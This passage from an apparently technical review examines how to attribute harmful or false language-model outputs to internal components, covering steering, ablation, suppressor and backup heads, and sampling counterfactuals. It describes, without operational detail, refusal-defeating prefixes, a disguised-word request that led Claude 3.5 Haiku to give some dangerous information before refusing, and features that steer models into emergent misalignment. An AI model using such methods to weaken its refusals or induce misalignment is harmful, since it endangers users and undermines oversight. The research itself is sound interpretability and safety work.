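Adding a vector also differs from removing a component, because the vector acts on every prompt, including those on which the corresponding feature would have been inactive, while setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed active features from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, one at a time and in many contexts, and recorded how the logits changed. Few features changed them in the same direction every time. Features tied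 to facts, such as which country a city is in, usually changed the logits in several directions. The effects were even more scattered for features that helped the model copy text or follow a rule from the prompt, since the right next word depended on what the prompt contained. A copying feature could therefore contribute to a refusal on one prompt and to a harmful answer on another. However, Hoang and colleagues didn't study harmful outputs, and a feature whose effects point in many directions might never reverse its effect on harm.

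Even when researchers remove a component, the replacement value can make its effect appear reversed. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, notes that setting a feature to a fixed value lowers its activity in some contexts and raises it in others. The same is true of replacing a feature's activity with its mean. Suppose a feature always pushes toward refusal and has a mean activity of 2, but on one dangerous prompt its activity is only 0.5, too low to prevent a harmful answer. Mean ablation raises the activity to 2 and produces a refusal. The single-case effect is then +1, as if the feature had caused the harm, although it only pushed too weakly toward refusal. An investigator can detect such a case by repeating the test with the activity set to zero.

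Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the newer evidence is mixed. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on 38 multiple-choice datasets. They compared the distance between the activity for desired and undesired answers with the spread within each group. The correlation between this ratio and the average effect of steering ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models. The geometric explanation therefore seems to hold for newer models, although averages can't show how many questions moved the wrong way. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models and found that many models did not improve and some got worse.

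Free-form answers are closer to what a safety investigator cares about than multiple-choice ones. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used multiple-choice questions to choose steering strengths for four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then had the models write freely on 24 prompts per behaviour. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 4. Steering changed flattery as intended: the average score was 1.35 when steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steering toward it. But steering toward refusal slightly lowered the average refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51, and steering against it lowered the score to 2.25. The score for hallucination, meaning invented facts, rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 in both directions. The samples are small and nobody checked the scores against human ratings, so the drop when steering toward refusal may not be meaningful. Still,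 even the average effect of steering may not carry over from multiple-choice questions to free text.

*Genesis Steering* (2026) reports a more favourable result for Tülu-3-8B, an open model. A single vector could switch the response to about 95% of prompts from two benchmarks of harmful requests without making the text degenerate. A prompt counts towards this figure if any of a range of strengths works, so the figure doesn't measure how many prompts would move the wrong way at one fixed strength, which is what matters for a component with a given level of activity.

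Reversals are common when researchers measure logits on multiple-choice questions, but it is much less clear how often they affect whether a free-form response is harmful. The closest direct evidence is a small test by Liu and colleagues on prompts about suicide, which suggests that reversals occur with a model's own components but cannot show how often.

### Explaining one output or repairing the model

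Showing that a component caused a harmful output does not establish that developers should remove or weaken it. Nancy Cartwright argued in 1979 that people need general causal laws to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. In one of her examples, an insurance company's customers lived longer than other people, but buying a policy was a poor strategy for living longer because the policy did not cause the difference. A causal fact about a single past prompt, like a correlation, therefore cannot justify a strategy by itself.

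In the 1,000-prompt example, removing the component would prevent 10 harmful outputs and cause 70 new ones. A developer would do better to remove it only on the kinds of prompts where it causes more harmful outputs than it prevents. Suppose, as before, that 100 of the prompts are not in English, and that 8 of these give harmful outputs with the component and 1 without it. The options compare as follows.

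| Where the developer removes the component | Harmful outputs per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40 |
| On every prompt | 100 |
| On prompts that are not in English | 33 |
| On exactly the 10 prompts where it causes harm | 30 |

The third option still relies on a general causal fact, but one about a narrower group of prompts, so explanation and repair conflict less than they first appear to. An investigator who traced several harmful outputs to the component might notice that most of the prompts were not in English. Having identified this group from the individual explanations, the investigator could measure the component's average effect on non-English prompts to find out whether the repair was worthwhile.

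If no simple description fits the 10 prompts, the developer needs a detector. Only two of its error rates matter here, because removing the component changes nothing on the other 920 prompts. If the detector finds a share $r$ of the 10 prompts on which the component causes harm, and wrongly selects a share $f$ of the 70 on which it prevents harm, the number of harmful outputs is

$$40 - 10r + 70f.$$

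This is an improvement only if $f$ is less than one seventh of $r$. A detector that finds 8 of the 10 prompts gives no improvement if it also selects 8 of the 70.

A detector for the 10 prompts is more useful if it works from the prompt or the model's early activity, before there is a response to check. One could also find the 10 by running every prompt with and without the component and checking which responses are harmful, but this requires a reliable way to recognise harmful responses. Anyone who had that could block them all, including the 30 that are harmful either way.

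Early activity does contain some of this information. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) grouped cases in which steering failed to produce the intended word. In 30 to 90% of the failures, depending on the setting, the prompt's activity pointed away from the steering direction, which researchers can check in advance. But 10 to 35% of the failures looked the same as successes on all five measurements. Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, adjusted the strength of steering for each prompt. On ten datasets, they report directional accuracies of 66 to 78%, about 17 percentage points higher on average than with a fixed set of strengths. If directional accuracy is the share of prompts that moved as intended, at least a fifth still did not.

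A repair limited to one group of prompts also gives attackers a reason to move their requests into that group. If a developer switched the component off for prompts that are not in English, an attacker could translate a request that the component would have blocked. The component's average effect on non-English prompts would then differ from what the developer had measured. In a related experiment, *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The steered models consistently became more vulnerable to prefixes designed to defeat refusals. A test on plainly worded harmful requests alone would have missed most of the damage, because the models largely continued to refuse those requests.

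### Features that protect against misalignment

Developers can also repair a model by strengthening a component that prevents harm. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) studied models fine-tuned on bad advice about one narrow topic. Such models can become malicious on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. OpenAI compared the activity of about two million features before and after fine-tuning, and examined the 1,000 whose activity fell most.

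Strengthening some of these features made the misaligned models behave well again. The most effective was the one whose activity had fallen furthest. It is most active where the assistant's reply begins, and OpenAI interprets it as representing the helpful assistant that the original model normally plays. Strengthening it reduced the misalignment score to below 1% in every misaligned model, while incoherent answers stayed below 1%. The other features that restored good behaviour all made answers less coherent.

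OpenAI also tried the reverse experiment, pushing against these features in the original model. Many of the features that best repaired a misaligned model did little to misalign the original one. Researchers could, however, use features that represent malicious characters to push a model either toward misalignment or away from it. OpenAI therefore describes the malicious features as active drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protective.

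Strengthening the assistant feature was thus sufficient to restore good behaviour in the misaligned models, but its normal activity does not seem necessary for good behaviour in the original one. The original model may have other protective features that remain active when researchers suppress one, or suppressing a protective feature may not by itself activate a malicious one. Suppressing several protective features at once would help to distinguish these explanations. OpenAI reports average scores, so the assistant feature could still make a few individual answers worse.

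The experiment also shows that an explanation of a harmful output can miss the best way to fix it. The assistant feature was less active in the misaligned models, so an attribution graph of a malicious answer would probably emphasise the malicious features. OpenAI found the assistant feature by comparing each model's activity before and after the harmful training. On the dependence view, the drop in the feature's activity may still have caused the malicious answers, since restoring that activity makes nearly all of them disappear.

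### Whether locating a cause shows where to edit

Finding a component with one intervention does not guarantee that a different intervention on it will work. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) looked for attention heads that make models comply with harmful requests hidden inside misleading text. Completely ablating carefully selected heads reduced compliance and left harmless behaviour mostly intact. But halving or doubling the heads' output, or changing where they attended, had weak and inconsistent effects, even on heads that ablation had identified as important. A developer who prefers a gentler edit than ablation therefore has to test it separately.

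What a feature responds to is an even less reliable guide to its effects. Researchers commonly name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Michael A. (2026) strengthened features that had been named this way for statements in which a model says it is not human. One model's text became contemplative instead, and another model began to speak as "we". Pushing along the features' directions also worsened performance on unrelated tasks, while pushing equally far in random directions did not. A developer who chose a feature by its name might therefore change something quite different from what she intended.

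An edit that works as intended can still have unwanted effects elsewhere. Raj accepted only steering strengths that kept losses within a set limit on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. With the limit at three percentage points, accuracy still fell by about 10 points on average on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that was not one of the three tests. The fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, so the damage was uneven.

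It may be possible to predict some of these side effects. Duan measured how consistently 300 features in each of four models changed the logits across contexts, and how much they disturbed other features. He then tried to predict both from properties he could calculate without steering, such as how close a feature's direction was to those of other features. These predictions were more accurate than simple ones based on how often or how strongly a feature was active. But the most informative properties differed between models, and the features he predicted would be cleaner did better on both measures only in GPT-2 small, the oldest of the four. In Llama 3.1 8B, they disturbed other features less, but their effects were no more consistent.

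## Suppressing and backup components found in language models

Steering changes a model from outside, but since 2022 researchers have also found components in unaltered models that make an output less likely even as the model produces it. The best-studied examples come from a simple grammar task unrelated to harm, but researchers know enough about them to apply all three views of causation.

### Heads that oppose the right name

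*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the repeated name, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3% of cases.

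They traced this ability to a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to direct later attention away from "John". Three "name movers" then attend to the remaining name and raise its logit. To find the heads that act on the logits directly, they used path patching, taking the replacement activity from sentences about three unrelated people. Patching the name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number gives the layer) greatly reduced the correct name's lead, while patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it. These two "negative name movers" also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to.

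Head 10.7 therefore makes "Mary" less probable in sentences that the model completes with "Mary". On the probability view, the model gives the right answer despite the head. The answer does not depend on the head's direct contribution, since removing that contribution would only increase the lead of "Mary" over the alternatives. The head's path to the output is active, but its contribution along that path works against "Mary". On all three views, the head did not cause the right answer.

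They could disagree about the 0.7% of sentences where "John" won. Head 10.7 generally pushes toward this error, but an error depends on the head only if "John" won by less than the head contributed. Ablating the head on those sentences alone would show how many of the errors depend on it. Wang and colleagues also made errors more common by adding a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time. The right name's average lead fell to 1.23, and the wrong name won 23% of the time. A single opposing head is more likely to decide the output when the lead is small.

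### How copy suppression works

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that head 10.7 is useful on ordinary web text. In their explanation, when the model is given the words "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict "love" as the next word because it has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love" because that word matches the current prediction. It then writes a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love", which makes the right word, "war", more probable.

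The head's weights support this account. In a simplified calculation, for 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head attended most strongly to the token that the model was predicting. In 84.7% of cases, the token it attended to was among the ten it suppressed most. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) also used weights to classify heads, and identified all three name movers as copying names and both negative heads as suppressing them.

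To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. The altered head could only lower the logit of a word it attended to, and only if that word was among the 5% of words in the text that the model was predicting most strongly. They compared the resulting predictions with the intact model's by calculating the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. Let $D_{\text{kept}}$ be the average divergence when only copy suppression remains, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ the average when the head's direct effect is replaced by its mean. The share explained is

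$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%.$$

The 76.9% figure is a share of the head's influence on predictions, averaged over web text, not the percentage of prompts on which the head suppresses copying.

A head can oppose the right answer on one task and still improve the model overall because of how training measures errors. The loss on each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the right token. In an invented example, the choice is between a copied word and one other word, and the head subtracts 2 from the copied word's logit.

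| Copied word | Its lead without the head | Its lead with the head | Loss without | Loss with | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | +1 | −1 | 1.31 | 0.31 | prevents an error |
| Right, by a wide margin | +3 | +1 | 0.05 | 0.31 | none |
| Right, by a narrow margin | +1 | −1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | causes an error |

The head reduces the loss by 1.00 in the first case and increases it by 0.26 in the second. If these were the only two kinds of text, the head would lower the average loss unless the second kind were nearly four times as common as the first. Sentences about Mary and John mostly resemble the second case, since McDougall and colleagues note that the negative heads do not suppress "Mary" enough to change the model's top prediction.

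In the third case, the head causes an error on all three views. If such text is rarer than the first kind, the head also makes errors less common on average. The head lowers the logit of a copied word each time, so a component can prevent errors on some prompts and cause them on others through the same function. However, McDougall and colleagues measured loss, which reflects every change in probability, so their result does not show how often the head turns a right answer into a wrong one.

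Copy suppression can also work for or against the right answer on the same task. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of Pythia-160M, another small model, in which head 9.5 suppresses the right name and head 8.9 suppresses the wrong one. An investigator who knows that a head suppresses copying still has to find out which word it suppresses on a given prompt.

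Nobody has established why such heads form. McDougall and colleagues found that removing head 10.7's direct effect changed GPT-2 Small from overconfident to underconfident on balance. The head may therefore form because it prevents confident mistakes, which training penalizes heavily. Alternatively, training may first produce crude copying and then a head that corrects it.

### Backups and self-repair

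When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the right name's lead fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The researchers selected the eight heads with the largest direct influence after the ablation and called them backup name movers. Four of these behaved much like the name movers even before the ablation, while the others copied both names or mainly the repeated one.

This is preemption in a real model. On the simplest dependence view, the name movers did not cause the answer "Mary", because the model would usually have given it without them. On the path view they did, because they attended to "Mary" and raised its logit. On the probability view, they get little credit if we compare only the intact model with the ablated one. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, they can count as causes if ablating them would change the answer while the backups are frozen at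 their normal activity. Wang and colleagues' ablation does not test this.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. Using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport someone plays, they removed one layer at a time by replacing its output. When they removed an attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the most probable token, also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups arise from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. But this model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only explanation.

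Both changes are examples of self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablation, but only the first involves a backup. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) explains the second with a component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later component that responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Ablating the earlier component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ even though no other component has taken over its function.

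Copy suppression contributes to self-repair because, once researchers ablate the name movers, the earlier layers predict "Mary" less strongly and the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair on this task. Backup heads, by contrast, attend more to a name when the name movers are removed, because they attend to it less while the name movers are copying it.

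Suppressors can also compensate for each other. If head 10.7 no longer lowers a word's logit, head 11.10 has more to suppress. Ablating a protective component that normally accounts for much of the suppression could therefore make it seem unimportant, because another takes over.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility belongs to the layer that acted in the intact network or to the parts that compensate after ablation, and suggest that theories of actual causation might help answer this. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, a backup that was inactive in the intact run is not a cause. Judged by its direct effect, a late layer that lowered the answer's logit was not a cause either, because it acted against the answer.

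### When self-repair overcorrects

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual heads on general text, using a million tokens for several of their models. Let $\Delta L$ be the change in the right token's logit after an ablation, and $\Delta D$ the change in the ablated head's direct contribution. They define self-repair as

$$\Delta L - \Delta D.$$

If removing a head takes away a direct contribution of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found self-repair in many late layers of different models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

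In such a case, the head's direct and total effects have opposite signs. If the token is harmful, path analysis would show that the head promoted it, while ablation would suggest that the head suppressed it. If the model produced the token, an investigator would need to freeze the later components to separate the head's direct effect from those components' response to the head's removal.

Part of this reaction comes from rescaling rather than from backups. Before calculating the logits, a transformer rescales its final vector according to its length. Removing a head that agrees with other components usually shortens the vector, so the rescaling enlarges the remaining contributions. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. Zero-ablating one head in Pythia-160M sometimes raised the token's logit even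 though the head had been directly promoting that token. Zero ablation can therefore create false reversals, although it also helps detect those that mean ablation creates. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the rescaling.

More recent work suggests that opposing contributions are common even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions averaged about −0.2 and fell as low as −0.4 for some pairs. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed how strongly the next layer opposed it. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models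 did not show this pattern, so it is not simply a larger-scale version of head 10.7's copy suppression.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and later layers remove the unsuitable ones. If so, one layer may make a harmful token more likely and the next may cancel that effect, so an investigator has to check that the effect reached the output. But their evidence is about whole layers and does not identify components that changed a harmful answer.

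### An effect that reversed during training

A component's influence can also change as the rest of the network develops. *Detection Without Suppression* reports a reversal on the naming task across versions of Pythia-160M saved during training. For a period early in training, the model usually preferred the repeated name. During that period, replacing the activity at the second "John" with activity from a sentence without a repeated name increased the right name's lead by 0.94. After the model recovered, the same intervention reduced the lead by 4.13.

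*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports nearly the same figures, +0.953 and −4.123, and offers an explanation. At the worst point, after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, only 32% of answers favoured the right name. The intervention changed the right name's average lead from −0.753 to +0.200 at that point, and from +3.790 to −0.333 in the fully trained model. Replacing the activity with random vectors of the same length had almost the same effects, so the reversal came from disrupting the information at that position rather than from inserting another name.

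The early model already had heads that copied the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin changed the name these heads read at the first mention of "John", the heads favored the new name instead. But head 8.9, which suppresses the repeated name in the trained model, directed less than 1% of its attention to the second "John", compared with 93% by the end of training. Replacing only this head's weights in the early model with their final values raised the right name's average lead from −0.753 to +0.849. The early model preferred the wrong name largely because copying had developed before suppression.

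On the probability view, the activity at the second "John" made the wrong name more likely in the early model, at least on average, and less likely later. Removing this activity reversed the early model's average preference, so many of its wrong answers probably depended on it. On the path view, the push toward error came partly from the copying heads. However, the intervention replaced everything in the residual stream at one position, so it does not show that a single head changed from harmful to helpful.

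Dahiya and Blondin found similar reversals in larger Pythia models, in two GPT-2 models and in OLMo-1B, though not necessarily through the same heads. They compared different versions of a model, not prompts within one version, but their results show that a developer cannot assume a component's average effect will stay the same after further training, even if the component has barely changed.

### Forbidden answers in Llama 2

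*Forbidden Facts*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that studied GPT-2 Small, came closer to showing that a suppressor caused a particular mistake. The team told Llama 2 to answer a factual question truthfully in one word without using a forbidden word. Forbidding the right answer reduced the odds that the model would give it by more than a thousandfold on average, compared with forbidding a wrong answer.

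To find what produced this drop, they divided the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components: its 1,024 attention heads, 32 feed-forward blocks and the initial representation of the prompt. They took each component's activity from a run where the right answer was forbidden and patched its direct contribution into a run where it was allowed. The 35 most important components together suppressed the answer as strongly as all 1,057. The top-ranked head alone reduced the answer's odds to about 43% of their previous value. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, it took 36 and 34 components to match the full effect.

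The suppressing heads sometimes attended to a word that was allowed. When the forbidden word was "floor", the model answered that the Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of "California" with 96.3% probability. When the instructions also described the assistant as being "from California", suppressing heads attended to "California" even though it was still allowed. Its probability fell to 17.7%, and the wrong answer "San Francisco" became the most probable. Patching only the top suppressing head with its activity from the original prompt made "California" the most probable answer again, at 37.3%.

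Assuming greedy decoding, the head's activity caused the wrong answer on the dependence view, relative to that replacement. It also lowered the probability of the right answer on that prompt. The head's activity was a cause on the path view too, because the head attended to "California" and suppressed it. If this head also ranked first across the dataset, then a component that makes forbidden answers rarer on average caused a mistake by suppressing an allowed answer.

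But using a forbidden word is a different fault from giving a false answer, and neither was harmful here. The experiment does not show that the head lowers the rate of false answers. In medicine, a component that suppresses the names of dangerous drugs might usually prevent harm, but cause it on one prompt by suppressing the name of the right antidote. The California example shows how this could happen, though the study did not test such a case.

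### A false answer after refusal switched off

Lindsey and colleagues traced two cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are closer to the kind of output a safety investigator would study. In the first, the model gave a false answer instead of declining to answer. The model has features that promote refusal and are active by default in ordinary conversation. Other features represent familiar people or topics and suppress this refusal. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the features for familiar names suppress the refusal and it answers "Basketball". When it is asked the same question about the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, it replies with an apology that it cannot find an answer.

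Strengthening the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin made the model name a sport, apparently at random. The model made a similar mistake without intervention when it was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and gave one he did not write. Some "known answer" features were active, but only weakly compared with their activity on the question about Jordan. Strongly inhibiting them increased the activity of the refusal features and eventually made the model decline to answer.

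The false answer arose by double prevention, because features for familiarity with Karpathy's name suppressed a refusal that would have prevented it. On the probability view, the features promoted the false answer by making a refusal less likely. They also promoted it on the path view, if suppression counts as a step in a path. Hall would say that the answer depended on the features but they did not produce it.

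The dependence verdict holds for the strong inhibition the researchers used, but it may not hold for ordinary ablation. They say that interesting effects generally required interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity, so setting the features to zero might not have made the model decline.

The familiarity features are also poor candidates for a component that lowers the rate of false answers, because they probably raise it. Without them, the model would presumably refuse more questions, including many that it would otherwise answer falsely. They also make true answers possible. The refusal features protect against false answers, and in this example the model gave one because those features were suppressed.

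### A refusal that came late

In the second case, a user disguised a word in a request for dangerous information, and Claude 3.5 Haiku supplied some of the information before refusing in the next sentence. The model had assembled the disguised word without representing the meaning of the whole request. After it wrote the word, two features that may be related to harm or refusal reached only about 30% and 10% of their peak activity on a direct request. Features for the dangerous request became strongly active only once the model began restating what the user wanted.

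If the two weak features were pushing toward refusal, the harmful text appeared despite them and did not depend on them. The missing activity mattered more, because when the researchers strongly activated a feature for the dangerous request at the earlier point, features for harmful requests became active and the model could refuse immediately. This is evidence that the harmful text depended on a protective feature's absence, but it does not show that an active protective feature helped cause the text.

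The eventual refusal began with "However". Features for harmful requests and for the start of a new sentence promoted this word, but one group of refusal features suppressed it and promoted "I", the usual start of a direct refusal. This group therefore promoted a different form of refusal from the one the model gave. On the probability view, "However" appeared despite these features. The word did not depend on their suppression of it, and their direct path to it was negative.

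This division between two ways of refusing suggests how a component that promotes refusal could cause a harmful output. Suppose that, without the component, the next word is "However" with probability 45%, "I" with 15% and a continuation of the harmful answer with 40%. Greedy decoding chooses "However", and the model refuses. With the component, the probabilities become 32%, 30% and 38%. The total probability of a refusal rises from 60% to 62%, but the most probable word now continues the harmful answer, so greedy decoding chooses it. If the model does not refuse later, it produces a harmful output that it would not have produced without the component, even though the component made an immediate refusal more probable. This is a hypothetical extension of the traced case, in which the model did refuse.

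Researchers also have to say what they held fixed, because the effect of removing the new-sentence features depends on it. When Lindsey and colleagues set these features to zero but froze the model's attention patterns, the model mostly refused directly. When they let attention change, the model continued to comply. The features' protective effect therefore seems to depend largely on changes in attention, so a test that froze attention would miss it.

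None of these experiments shows that one component both lowers the rate of harmful outputs and caused a particular one. The tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku involve harmful or false text, but they do not measure a protective component's average effect and then find a harmful answer that disappears when that component is ablated. The small test by Liu and colleagues on prompts about suicide came close, but the original responses were unclear rather than demonstrably harmful.

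## What random sampling adds to the question

Most of the but-for verdicts so far assume greedy decoding. When a model samples instead, separate software called the sampler draws each token at random from the probabilities the model computes. A component influences the probabilities but not the draw. To determine whether a harmful output would have occurred without the component, one therefore has to say what the same draw would have produced from different probabilities.

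Suppose that the next token determines what kind of answer the model gives, and that it has three possible values.

| Next token | With the component | Without it | Removal multiplies the probability by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Harmful | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Harmless but off-topic | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 |

On this prompt the component halves the probability of a harmful token, from 30% to 15%, but the sampler draws one anyway. If an investigator ablates the component and samples again, she will get a harmless token 70% of the time. Getting one does not show that the component caused the harm, because she would get a harmless token 85% of the time by sampling again from the intact model. A fresh draw changes the random element as well as the component, so she cannot use it to determine what the original draw would have given without the component.

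### The Gumbel-max rule

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, faced the same problem in medicine. They wanted to know whether particular patients who died under a doctor's care would have lived under a treatment policy a computer had learned. Their method divides a random event into noise, which the treatment cannot affect, and a fixed rule that turns the noise and the probabilities into an outcome. They then keep the noise, change the probabilities and apply the rule again.

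For a language model, their rule gives each token $j$ a random number $g_j$ from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability $p_j$, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_j\,(\log p_j + g_j), \qquad g_j = -\log(-\log u_j),$$

where each $u_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Over many draws, each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires. The following table applies the rule to two invented sets of noise, both of which give the harmful token when the component is present.

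| | Refusal | Harmful | Off-topic | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draw: noise | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | |
| Total with the component | −0.22 | 0.10 | −2.00 | harmful |
| Total without it | −1.61 | 0.80 | 0.31 | harmful |
| Second draw: noise | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | |
| Total with the component | −0.22 | 0.10 | −1.00 | harmful |
| Total without it | −1.61 | 0.80 | 1.31 | off-topic |

In the second draw, the harmful output depended on the component, because the noise favoured the off-topic token enough for that token to win once the component stopped suppressing it.

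Because the noise stays the same, another token can overtake the winner only if its total rises by more than the winner's. Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability. If the sampler drew token $i$ from probabilities $p$, it would have drawn a different token $j$ from probabilities $q$ only if

$$\frac{q_j}{p_j} > \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Under this rule, a component that lowers the rate of harmful outputs can be a but-for cause of a harmful token only if removing the component multiplies some other token's probability by a larger factor than the harmful token's. In the example, the off-topic token meets this condition and the refusal does not.

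The condition excludes many protective components. If a component only lowers the logit of the harmful token, removing it raises that token relative to all the others, so none of them can overtake it. To the extent that head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small only suppresses copying, it can't be a but-for cause of a sampled word that it was suppressing. A component that makes a harmful token less likely and still causes it must lower the logit of a harmless token even more.

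If there are only two outcomes, no third one can overtake. Oberst and Sontag prove that stability then implies monotonicity, so a component that lowers the probability of harm on a prompt never causes harm on that prompt. The answer therefore depends on how the outcomes are categorized. If the investigator had combined refusals and off-topic answers as "harmless" and attached the noise to the two remaining categories, she would have found that no harmful output depended on the component.

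With three tokens, some do. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, derive the probability that the rule gives the same token $i$ from both sets of probabilities. For each token $j$, compare its probability with that of $i$, once with the component and once without it, and call the larger of the two ratios $m_j$. For $i$ itself, $m_i$ is 1. The probability is then

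$$\frac{1}{\sum_j m_j}.$$

For the harmful token, this is 1/(1 + 5.33 + 1.67), or 0.125. The intact model draws that token with probability 0.15, so removing the component leaves the output harmful in 0.125/0.15, or 5 in 6, of the cases where the intact model draws it. In the other 1 in 6, the model gives the off-topic answer.

### Other rules give other answers

A coupling is a rule that pairs draws from one set of probabilities with draws from another. The maximal coupling makes the two outcomes match as often as possible. Because the harmful token is more probable without the component than with it, this coupling can keep every harmful draw harmful when the component is removed, so the component is never a but-for cause. Over all draws, the token stays the same 40% of the time under the maximal coupling, only slightly more than the 37.5% under Gumbel-max. But the whole difference comes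 from the harmful draws, which are the ones an investigator cares about.

Lorberbom and colleagues prove that no single sampler with shared noise produces the maximal coupling for every pair of distributions, even with only three outcomes. An investigator who always used this coupling to work out what a sampler would have done would therefore have to assume different samplers for different components.

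A third rule, inverse-CDF sampling, lays the tokens end to end in a fixed order along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. The sampler draws one random number and picks the token whose stretch contains it. If the order is refusal, harmful, off-topic, the harmful stretch runs from 0.80 to 0.95 with the component. Without the component, everything above 0.50 belongs to the off-topic token. Every draw that gives the harmful token with the component would therefore have given the off-topic token without it, so the component is a but-for cause of every harmful output. If the harmful token came first or last in the order, every harmful draw would still have been harmful without the component.

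Oberst and Sontag object to this sensitivity to order. In an example with four outcomes, they describe an intervention that makes outcome 3 less likely and does not change the probability of outcome 2. Under one ordering, a case that ended in outcome 2 would have ended in outcome 3 with the intervention. Stability rules this out, but no data could refute the ordering, because all the orderings predict the same frequencies.

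In the three-token example, stability rules out a change from harmful to refusal, but it allows any share of the harmful draws, from none to all, to become off-topic. The figure of 1 in 6 comes from the Gumbel noise. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) shows that other rules besides Gumbel-max satisfy stability, which answers a question Oberst and Sontag had left open.

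Haugh and Singal also question whether stability is the right requirement. In their example, a treatment raises the chance of the best outcome from 50% to 60%, lowers the chance of a middling one from 30% to 20%, and leaves the chance of the worst at 20%. Even if doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse off, stability allows that a patient who had the middling outcome without treatment could have had the worst one with it, because the treatment makes the worst outcome more likely relative to the middling one. Haugh and Singal prefer to consider every mechanism that fits what is known and calculate the lowest and highest answers those mechanisms give.

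In the three-token example, this approach gives a range from 0 to 100%, as Tian and Pearl's bounds on the probability of necessity did for rate-lowering components. The bounds are more useful if the component raised the probability of harm on this particular prompt, which it may do even if it lowers the average rate. If it raised that probability from 5% to 50%, at least 90% of the harmful draws depended on it under any coupling.

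### From one token to a whole answer

A response usually contains many tokens, and an early one changes the probabilities of all that follow. Suppose a component affects only whether the model opens its answer with a warning or with the substance.

| Opening | Frequency with the component | Frequency without it | Harm follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 90% | 10% | 5% |
| Direct | 10% | 90% | 50% |

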